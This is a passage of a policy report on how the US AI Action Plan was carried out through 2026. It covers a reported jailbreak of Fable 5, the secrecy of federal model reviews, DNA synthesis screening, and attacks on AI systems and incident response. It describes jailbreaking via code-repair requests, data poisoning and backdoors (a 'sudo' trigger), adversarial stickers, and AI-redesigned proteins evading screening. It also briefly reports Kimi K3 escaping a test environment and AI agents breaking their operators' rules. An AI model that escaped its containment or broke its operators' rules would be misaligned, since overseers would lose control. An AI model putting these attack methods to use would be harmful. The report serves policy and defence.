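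Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, the company had received only verbal evidence of one limited method, asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak, and that defenders used this ability every day.

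The example shows how hard it is to draw the line. A model must find a flaw in a program before it can fix it, so an attacker could ask for a repair and then exploit the flaw the model describes. A developer that blocked every such request would also block ordinary programmers. Anthropic argued that the government would halt nearly all new frontier models if it applied the same standard to everyone.

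That account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours before release, and none of them had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. This supports the company's account, and outsiders can assess it. The government may also have had evidence that it did not show Anthropic, but the public has no way to weigh any such evidence.

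CAISI played a small part. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the unit seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and that its director was briefed on the model's abilities, but that the results had little influence. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer described a "war of influence" over it among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI was also peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

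Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad. Earlier in the year the government had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". In April the White House had removed a former Anthropic researcher from the leadership of CAISI within days. These events don't prove that the suspension was political. But CAISI published no comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, which would have let outsiders judge whether the government was treating Anthropic's model differently from one with the same abilities.

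The episode could strengthen or weaken the voluntary framework. Some companies may now submit models early in the hope of avoiding a sudden ban. Others may conclude that early access only gives officials material to use against them, since Anthropic's cooperation before the launch did not protect it.

### A framework for invited companies

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. Another official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the morning of 4 August, when the White House was due to brief them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. This is surprising, because Trump had told the agencies to design the framework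 "with AI developers".

At the briefing, officials told the companies that they would not release the framework publicly but would hold a public event to promote it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that firms that weren't at the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

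Thierer's charge goes too far if it refers to the text of the order, which creates no licence that officials could withhold. It is more plausible as a description of how companies experience the system. By August they had seen the government shut down one developer's models and delay another's, and the framework was the only process available for finding out in advance what officials would accept.

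The secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview largely excluded open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the document. Small developers have to decide whether to hand over their most valuable asset without seeing the rules their larger competitors have read.

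The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In early September, critics sued federal agencies over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

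### How much secrecy is justified?

The White House did not answer Semafor's question about why it was keeping the framework private. There is still a reasonable case for some secrecy, especially about the tests themselves. The NSA may want to test models on software flaws that only it knows about, and publishing those tests would reveal the flaws. Developers could also adjust a model to score just under a published threshold. The order also promises companies confidentiality and intellectual property protection, which should make them more willing to volunteer.

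These arguments are weaker for the results than for the tests, and weakest for the rules. CAISI has published scores while keeping its exercises private. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the framework's rules on how long the government may keep a copy of a model or who may see it. The agencies could black out any sensitive passages and publish the rest.

Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, argued for publication by appealing to the administration's own priorities. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) on 26 June, he supported the NSA's new role and praised its expertise. He argued that CAISI's reports served a different purpose, because they helped American researchers build on each other's work and helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He asked the two men to let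 CAISI continue alongside the other agencies and publish "to the extent possible".

Budd's argument is hard to answer on the administration's own premises. The plan's drafters wanted American companies to know about the weaknesses of Chinese models, and a classified report cannot warn a hospital's software buyer. But Budd does not claim in his letter that the public has a right to know about American models, so an administration could satisfy him completely by publishing only its findings about China.

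Khanna, a Democrat from California, pressed harder on China. He said the plan explicitly directs CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese models, which slightly overstated his case, because the words "as appropriate" leave CAISI free not to publish. He asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to justify the halt, the missing notice about company agreements and the removal of two directors. He argued more convincingly that the government should be telling people more about Chinese models at a time when some experts put them only three to six months behind and a security researcher had reported that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment onto the open internet.

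In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the NSA director should not both set the standard and judge models against it, because no outsider has the access and expertise to catch mistakes. It proposed that the Defense Department bring in independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision.

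The proposal's advantage is that the tests could stay secret. Its weakness is that the centres depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, and the NSA is part of that department. The centres would be independent of OpenAI but less clearly independent of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking. The Federation's second proposal, that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, is simpler, and I can see no security objection to it. At present a bank or power company cannot know why a competitor got a powerful model first.

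The security agencies do publish some information. On 2 December the national cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and messages private. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not name the affected systems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House repeated this assessment the next day, after meeting companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord.

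The agencies may have been right to leave out the names, since criminals would target a system publicly known to be weak. But the December statement gives a conclusion without evidence, so a bank that reads it can only decide whether to trust the agencies. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, included enough detail for critics to dispute its conclusion.

### "Super intelligence" and a closer White House

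On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". They must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, and "will not acknowledge" the old term where the order applies. The order does not change the wording of laws or require agencies to alter earlier documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

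The order applies federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence to "super intelligence", according to the section quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That definition covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which includes a program that predicts how many buses a city will need. This may change, because Kratsios must propose a new legal definition to the president.

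The order requires officials to change only the words they use, but this is awkward for safety work. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every field, and some of their gravest worries are about that system in particular. A federal official who wants to write about it now has no distinct word for it, because the official term also covers the bus program.

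By 12 October, news reports were calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name puts innovation before standards, but there is no sign that the renaming changed the unit's tasks.

A more substantial change, in who directs the unit, was under way at the same time. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which carries a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit six months earlier. If that is right, White House officials were helping to run CAISI from about April, before Trump signed the June order and they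 told it to stop publishing.

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people welcomed the idea, arguing that being closer to the president would bring a small unit prominence and perhaps money. The Fable 5 episode, in which CAISI had the test results but others made the decision, gives that argument weight. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also objected that treating model safety as a matter of national security pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

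Because the arrangement is informal, CAISI is still officially part of the Commerce Department. A member of Congress who wants to know why a report never appeared would write to Lutnick, as Khanna did, while the person who stopped it might work in the White House. An informal arrangement also depends heavily on who holds the job. Later in November, Trump replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported. The publication halt was never a published rule, so the White House could lift or extend it without telling anyone.

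## What did the plan require for biosecurity, and was it carried out?

The AI Action Plan has three recommendations on biosecurity. The Trump administration has turned the most important one into a policy, backed by penalties, that requires scientists with federal biology funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The policy came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the plan, and does not take full effect until October 2027. There has been much less progress on another recommendation, that suppliers share data on suspicious customers.

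The biosecurity section fills about half of the plan's last page. To keep malicious actors from using AI to make pathogens and other harmful molecules, the White House proposes to screen for such people, build better screening tools, and eventually persuade allies to adopt the same measures. Most of these measures concern the supply of DNA rather than AI models. The plan does not explain why, but someone who has the design of a virus still has to make it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make something dangerous and being able to make it.

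### How much does AI add to the danger?

AI might help novices do work they otherwise could not, and help experts do it faster. The evidence on novices is mixed. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But a person who knows how to grow cells in a dish can still contaminate them, so answering such questions correctly doesn't show that someone can do the work.

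In 2025 an organisation called Active Site tested novices in a "wet lab", a real laboratory with cells and liquids, and found that language models gave them no clear advantage. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later studied the transcripts to find out why. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models often gave wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

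That explanation makes the result less reassuring, because developers can reduce wrong advice, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those the novices used. A better model would not have helped the novices much if they had failed only for lack of laboratory practice. The trial is good evidence about the models of 2025 but weak evidence about their successors. Neither the trial nor high scores on written questions support The Decoder's headline.

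AI has more clearly helped experts. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes two projects. In one, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria and might lead to new treatments. In the other, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients for making a standard protein. Over six rounds, the cost of ingredients per gram of protein fell about 40%, from $698 to $422. People still had to keep the laboratory running. Well-equipped specialists ran both projects for harmless purposes, so the projects provide little evidence of what a lone amateur could do.

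Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, told the Hindustan Times (*Silicon meets DNA*) that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance, but that defences should be built now. Screening suits this uncertainty well because a supplier can check an order without knowing whether the design came from a chatbot, a specialised biology model or a textbook.

### How a supplier screens an order

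Suppose a university laboratory working on an anthrax vaccine needs part of a gene from the bacterium that causes the disease. A researcher pastes the 800-letter sequence into the order form on a DNA company's website.

The company's software compares those letters with databases of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and finds a match. Most orders, such as one for the gene that makes a jellyfish glow, would match nothing. A match does not necessarily mean the customer intends harm, since people who study dangerous microbes need those microbes' genes.

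Next, the company checks the customer. It confirms that the researcher works where she claims to, that the university does this kind of research and that the delivery address belongs to the university. It also asks what the DNA is for, and it might call the university's biosafety officer to confirm. It then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. The vaccine researcher would probably get her DNA a few days late. If the checks had discredited her story, the company should have reported the order to the FBI. In either case it keeps a record so that investigators can later trace who bought what.

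Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive for companies, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. His company and many others belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed on a common screening procedure. He calls this useful but "largely an honor system", because a company that skips the checks may win the order.

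Matching sequences against a database of known threats works best when a new threat resembles an old one, but AI can produce sequences that look unfamiliar. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested screening software against proteins that AI had redesigned. Some of the redesigned sequences got past the software, Hindustan Times reports. The researchers ran the tests entirely on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared.

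The study shows that screening software can fall behind AI design tools, but that its makers can repair it quickly when researchers warn them in advance. It does not show how well the repaired software would work against newer tools. Certifying the software once would therefore be of little use, and someone has to keep testing it and paying for updates.

### What the plan asked for

The plan's main biosecurity recommendation is to require every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers and machines that have "robust" screening, and to enforce that requirement rather than rely on suppliers' own statements. It also recommends that OSTP bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data so they can spot fraudulent or malicious customers. The remaining recommendation, on building national security evaluations of AI, is repeated from the section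 on frontier models and does not mention biology.

The requirement built on OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the Biden White House published on 29 April 2024 under Executive Order 14110. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) OSTP said that managing the risks of AI would let the country "seize its benefits in synthetic biology". The Action Plan kept the measure's content and most of this justification.

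Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) sorts a supplier's duties under the framework into six actions. These include the steps that the anthrax order went through. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary on an online forum, also lists some basic information security. A supplier could post its statement of compliance on a public website or send it to the customer and the funding agency, and could use a federal form on omb.report for the statement. The framework also applied to research abroad that American agencies paid for (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

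Besides asking for enforcement, the plan extends the rule to "all institutions" that receive federal money for "scientific research", whereas the framework covered only federally funded life sciences. The plan's wording would include, for example, a materials laboratory that uses DNA to build tiny structures and has a federal physics grant, which the framework might well not have covered.

The Trump administration had already asked for a stronger rule before the plan, in Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which Trump signed on 5 May 2025. EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), a comment from a biological engineering research group, explains that the order directed OSTP to update the framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening. According to ChinaTalk, the administration promised a bigger and more enforceable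 version than Biden's.

Trump's order went further than the plan in one respect, by calling for legislative proposals within 180 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed that call in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and wanted Congress to extend screening to laboratories without federal funding. The plan does not recommend legislation for those laboratories. The plan's new contribution was data sharing between suppliers. The 2024 framework had suppliers report suspicious orders to the FBI but created no exchange among them.

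### Eighteen months without a settled rule

The plan recommended a rule that another part of the same White House, OSTP, was already supposed to be finishing. OSTP's new framework was due in early August 2025, about two weeks after the plan came out, and was fifteen months late.

Scientists and suppliers could not easily tell which rules applied in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concludes that the May order canceled the existing requirements and left the future of screening uncertain. On its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, said only that agencies would "revise or replace" the framework, and that statement was still there in September 2026.

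The old framework had also set a date for a much harder standard. From 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers were to make efforts to screen for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it did not come from an organism on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described this as a move from screening for resemblance to screening for function. This is the right direction when AI can design proteins, but it is difficult because nobody can reliably infer a protein's function from its sequence. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram reported that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to comply. Ram treated the date as binding, but others thought the whole framework had lapsed more than a year earlier.

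The delay probably had little effect on the large companies, since many had screened voluntarily for years, but it gave less careful ones another eighteen months without a credible threat of consequences. It also qualifies Dean Ball's remark that the provisions with deadlines are the ones in executive orders, because biosecurity had an order, a deadline and a place in the plan, and OSTP still missed the deadline by more than a year.

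### The policy of November 2026

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The White House issued it under Trump's May 2025 order, so its authority comes from that order and not from the plan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains the details in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

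| | Framework of April 2024 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Federally funded life sciences research | All institutions with federal funding for scientific research | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, including those who get it through another recipient |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Something firmer than "voluntary attestation" | NIST tests the screening; suppliers need certification |
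| Consequences for buyers | A condition of funding, with little checking | "Enforcement mechanisms", not specified | Immediate loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion |
| Machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Manufacturers should build in screening | Covered, without detail | A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Warnings about suspicious orders | Suppliers report to the FBI | Suppliers share data with one another | Suppliers and screeners report to federal authorities |

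A supplier that wants to sell to federally funded customers must become an "Adherent Supplier". It must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the screening tools and the suppliers for weaknesses. If the policy had been fully in force when the vaccine researcher placed her order, the company could not have relied on its own statement that it screened her properly.

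The penalties fall mainly on buyers. If one researcher orders a gene from an uncertified company, her whole university may lose funding at once, and the government can bar it from federal money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own purchases, which no federal agency has the staff to do for them. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expects this to create a great deal of work for university biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*.

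The government did what the plan recommended on enforcement, and in more detail than the plan had offered. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the step from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt also approved, though he found some of the key wording vague. The policy's coverage falls a little short of the plan. The materials laboratory with the physics grant may be outside the policy again, unless its university's biology funding brings it under the policy.

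The stricter rule for machines matters because a laboratory with its own DNA printer does not need to order DNA from a company. But the rule applies only to new machines. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back the older machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require either.

Reporting could also cause problems. Verified screeners must send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns that they could not resolve. Read literally, this would require a report on the vaccine researcher's order even though the company was satisfied that she was genuine. NIST still has to standardise the procedures, and if it does this badly, investigators will receive many reports about legitimate scientists and may overlook a real threat.

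None of this is the exchange between suppliers that the plan proposed. NTI lists reporting to the government among the policy's strengths but mentions no way for companies to warn each other. OSTP may have held private meetings about such an exchange. Federal authorities could also pass warnings on to suppliers, but investigators have reasons to keep open cases quiet.

The policy was a month old in December 2026, and the government is phasing it in over 340 days, so there is no record of enforcement yet. NIST is the most likely source of further delay. Its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts it will have the money for so much work in so little time. Suppliers cannot qualify without a verified screener, and laboratories cannot comply without qualified suppliers. If NIST falls behind, the White House will have to choose between postponing the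 rule and accepting suppliers' own statements again.

### Customers without federal money

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The White House wrote that agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found nothing in the text that would bring this about. Some suppliers will probably screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, because it is awkward to screen orders from universities but not from start-ups. However, a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for checks that its competitors skip.

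Foreign suppliers are another gap. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are Chinese. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign companies want access to the American market. This could plausibly lead to the international adoption the plan aimed for without a treaty. Foreign companies would have more reason to comply if the rules covered more of the American market, but at present they cover only the federally funded part.

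Two bills in Congress would go further. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, and ChinaTalk also credits Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the commerce secretary would have to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and the government would review its scattered powers over biosecurity and plan how to fill the gaps. The House bill, H.R. 10197, is also bipartisan. It was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee that day, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). California also has a bill, and Gammack fears a patchwork of state rules that would be hard to administer.

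Support for a law is unusually wide. On 3 June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials published GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), reports that leaders of American DNA companies also signed. FAI helped to organise the letter, and Ball returned to the think tank after drafting the plan.

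The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate a different industry, since, as ChinaTalk notes, the burden of screening falls on DNA suppliers and hardly touches the companies that build models. The suppliers' support is more telling because they would pay for the screening, although they also have a commercial motive, as a law would stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping the checks. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, makes this commercial case, arguing that companies which meet American standards would gain an advantage. Hopkins sees a risk of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For example, companies that already screen might lobby for a standard that their own software already meets. Independent testing by NIST would be a reasonable protection.

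Gronvall has a different reservation. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, since people can produce dangerous pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which, unlike screening, would also help in a natural pandemic. Her argument is a good reason not to rely on screening alone, but it hardly justifies leaving private orders unchecked, because screening costs little compared with these measures.

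A law would also last longer. The November policy is an executive document that the government must review at least every four years and a future president could revise or withdraw. Trump ordered Biden's framework replaced barely a year after it was published. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills, cover every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers, and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. It wants the merged bill passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill the present Congress has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

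## How did the plan deal with attacks on AI systems and with AI incidents?

In the AI Action Plan, the White House mostly dealt with attacks on AI systems by asking agencies to extend ordinary cybersecurity to cover them. It asked agencies to share warnings, help developers guard their secrets, build defences into the government's own systems and prepare for AI failures. It is unclear what agencies have done about several of these requests. Incident response has also grown to include procedures that the plan never mentioned, for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules without being told to.

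### Two kinds of attack

The White House named data poisoning and "adversarial example attacks" as threats to AI in critical infrastructure. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from, as in the experiment that taught a model to answer the word "sudo" with gibberish. Suppose a water company trains a model on years of sensor readings to raise an alarm when the supply is contaminated. Someone with access to the records adds a few hundred false entries that label one unusual pattern (a drop in chlorine while a certain pump is running) as normal. The model passes its tests, because nobody thinks to test that pattern, and raises no alarm when the attacker later causes it.

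In an adversarial example attack, the attacker alters the input to a model that was trained on clean data. Suppose the gate of a military base has a camera and a model that recognises vehicles. An attacker sticks a printed pattern on the side of a truck. A guard would see a truck with an odd sticker, but the model classes it as an ambulance and opens the gate.

A virus scanner would find nothing wrong in either case, because the software is running as its programmers wrote it. The plan wanted safety-critical AI to have warning instruments for such cases. For the water company, this might be a simple chlorine alarm beside the model, so that engineers notice when the two disagree. But the plan calls for these instruments only in its argument, and none of the three recommendations that follow would require a water company to install anything.

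### What happened to each provision

When the plan came out, R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) praised it for treating cybersecurity as a foundational priority but warned that the real challenge would be carrying out the plan.

| Provision | Lead in the plan | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for sharing threat information (AI-ISAC) | Homeland Security | Unclear; Trump ordered a Treasury clearinghouse with a similar job in June 2026 |
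| Guidance for companies on AI threats | Homeland Security | Partly done; its cybersecurity agency and allies published guidance on AI agents in May 2026 |
| Sharing of known AI vulnerabilities | Several agencies | Unclear |
| Help for developers against hackers and insiders | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI | Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work on this with industry in June 2026 |
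| Standards for high-security data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | Unclear; the same June instruction covers data-centre security but not standards |
| Refinement of the Responsible AI framework | Defense | Unclear |
| Intelligence standard on AI assurance | Director of National Intelligence | Unclear |
| AI in the standards for incident response teams | NIST | Under way; workshop in May 2026, first practices in October |
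| AI in the federal incident playbooks | None named | Unclear |

"Unclear" does not mean that nothing happened. An agency can revise an internal toolkit or pass on a warning without announcing it.

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, helps companies in an industry warn each other about attacks. Banks and electricity companies have had them for years. The AI-ISAC would do the same for attacks on AI across all critical infrastructure. If the water company discovered the false records, for example, the centre could warn other utilities that had bought data from the same supplier.

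In June 2026, Trump gave a similar job to a different department, the Treasury, in Executive Order 14409 on models' hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service describes the Treasury's new clearinghouse as a central store of information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. Its work would overlap with the AI-ISAC's, but it is mainly for finding and repairing software flaws, which AI has made much easier to find, while the AI-ISAC was for threats to AI systems themselves. If the clearinghouse has taken the AI-ISAC's place, the poisoned water model could easily get less attention than a flaw in a popular web browser.

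The government has made more visible progress on guidance for companies. On 1 May 2026 CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) presented it as guidance on adopting AI agents, so it mostly covers prevention, whereas the plan had asked for guidance on responding to threats and fixing vulnerabilities.

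NIST also asked companies in January how they protect AI agents against hijacking, backdoors and data poisoning (Collins, 2026, *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*). It was concerned that such attacks could threaten public safety and slow the adoption of AI.

### Theft and data centres

The theft of a frontier model is a safety problem as well as a commercial loss for its developer, because the thief can use the model as freely as anyone can use an open-weight one.

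The clearest follow-up to the plan's request for help against theft is in NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. This could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support. Neither Homeland Security nor CAISI is on that list, although the plan gave both leading roles. The security agencies took over this work and the most sensitive model testing in the same month.

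The plan said that the data centres that will run AI on the government's secrets must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and the White House wanted new technical standards to achieve this. A standard could, for instance, limit how fast data may leave the building. A large model's weights might fill a terabyte, so if the outgoing connection carried only 100 megabytes an hour, a thief would need more than a year to send them. The model's written answers could still get out because they take up very little space, so the limit would cause little disruption at a classified site with a few hundred users.

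NSPM-11 does not replace such a standard. Technical help from the NSA may make a particular data centre much safer, but an official choosing between two sites still has no standard to compare them against.

### Assurance in the armed forces and intelligence agencies

The plan's section on "secure-by-design" systems covers AI that the government relies on. Secure-by-design systems have protection built in from the start. For example, a tool that translates intercepted messages could be built without any way to send data, so that an instruction hidden in one message could not make it leak the others.

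The section recommends that the Defense Department continue to refine its Responsible AI and generative AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits, with help from NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It also recommends that ODNI publish a standard on AI assurance under an existing intelligence directive on AI.

It is unclear whether the Defense Department has revised its Responsible AI documents since the plan came out. The White House set no deadline and did not say what should improve, so even a change of a few words would satisfy the recommendation. The best available hint of the department's attitude is its dispute with Anthropic over "any lawful purpose", which suggests that it wanted companies to impose fewer limits on military use. The department could still keep strict limits of its own. The status of the intelligence standard is also unclear.

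NSPM-11 is firmer evidence. In the memorandum, Trump sets out two aims that are in tension. He wants national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff. He also wants any AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" by design, and to operate within the law and government policy. In ordinary usage, a reliable system works consistently, a steerable one follows directions, and a controllable one lets its operators stop or correct it.

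Two of the three subjects of the plan's research programme, control and robustness, have therefore become requirements for AI in use. This is a gain because agencies have to follow a presidential memorandum, whereas the plan only made recommendations. Interpretability, the third subject, is not among the four qualities. Leaving it out is realistic, since nobody could yet build a frontier model that meets a strict interpretability requirement, but it lets agencies adopt models whose decisions no one can explain, despite the plan's own warnings about opacity.

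Applying the four words also requires tests. An official has to know how often a model may ignore a correction before it stops counting as controllable. The planned intelligence standard would be a natural place to set that limit, so the standard matters more now than it did in July 2025.

### Preparing for systems that fail

The plan's section on AI incidents aimed to keep damage to critical services small "if systems fail". The plan asked NIST to add AI to the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams, including the "fly-away kits" that teams take to emergencies.

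The plan also recommended changes to CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which give civilian agencies standard procedures for handling break-ins and newly discovered flaws. The changes would require an agency's head of information security to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI where appropriate. This is sensible because a security team that finds a poisoned model may not know which services depend on it.

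NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. Raunak and Cihon (2026), who work for NIST and CAISI, put the plan's text on their opening slides under the title "NIST Tasking", presenting the recommendation as an assignment.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes three difficulties that participants raised:

- **Detection.** Tools that watch networks and logins may miss a change in a model's behaviour, or an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document.
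- **Containment.** An agent may have access to email, payments and a customer database at once, so disconnecting one computer may not stop it. Responders also have to cancel its permissions.
- **Investigation.** A model can respond differently to nearly identical inputs, so investigators may be unable to make it repeat the failure.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, advised that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone starts using it, because it can take weeks to find out why a system went wrong. For example, a hospital whose scheduling model starts cancelling operations needs to know right away whether to switch it off and what staff will use instead.

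Much of the existing guidance defines an incident as something an attacker does to a computer system. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traced NIST's guidance back to 1991 and pointed out that an AI system can be the victim, which fits the usual definition, but can also play other parts, such as writing more convincing phishing emails for an attacker. CISA's first exercise on AI security incidents had the same emphasis as the existing guidance. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 experts met at a Microsoft office in Virginia to practise for incidents that put an AI system, its information or connected systems at risk. Two months after NIST's workshop, an AI system carried out an attack itself.

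### The attack on Hugging Face

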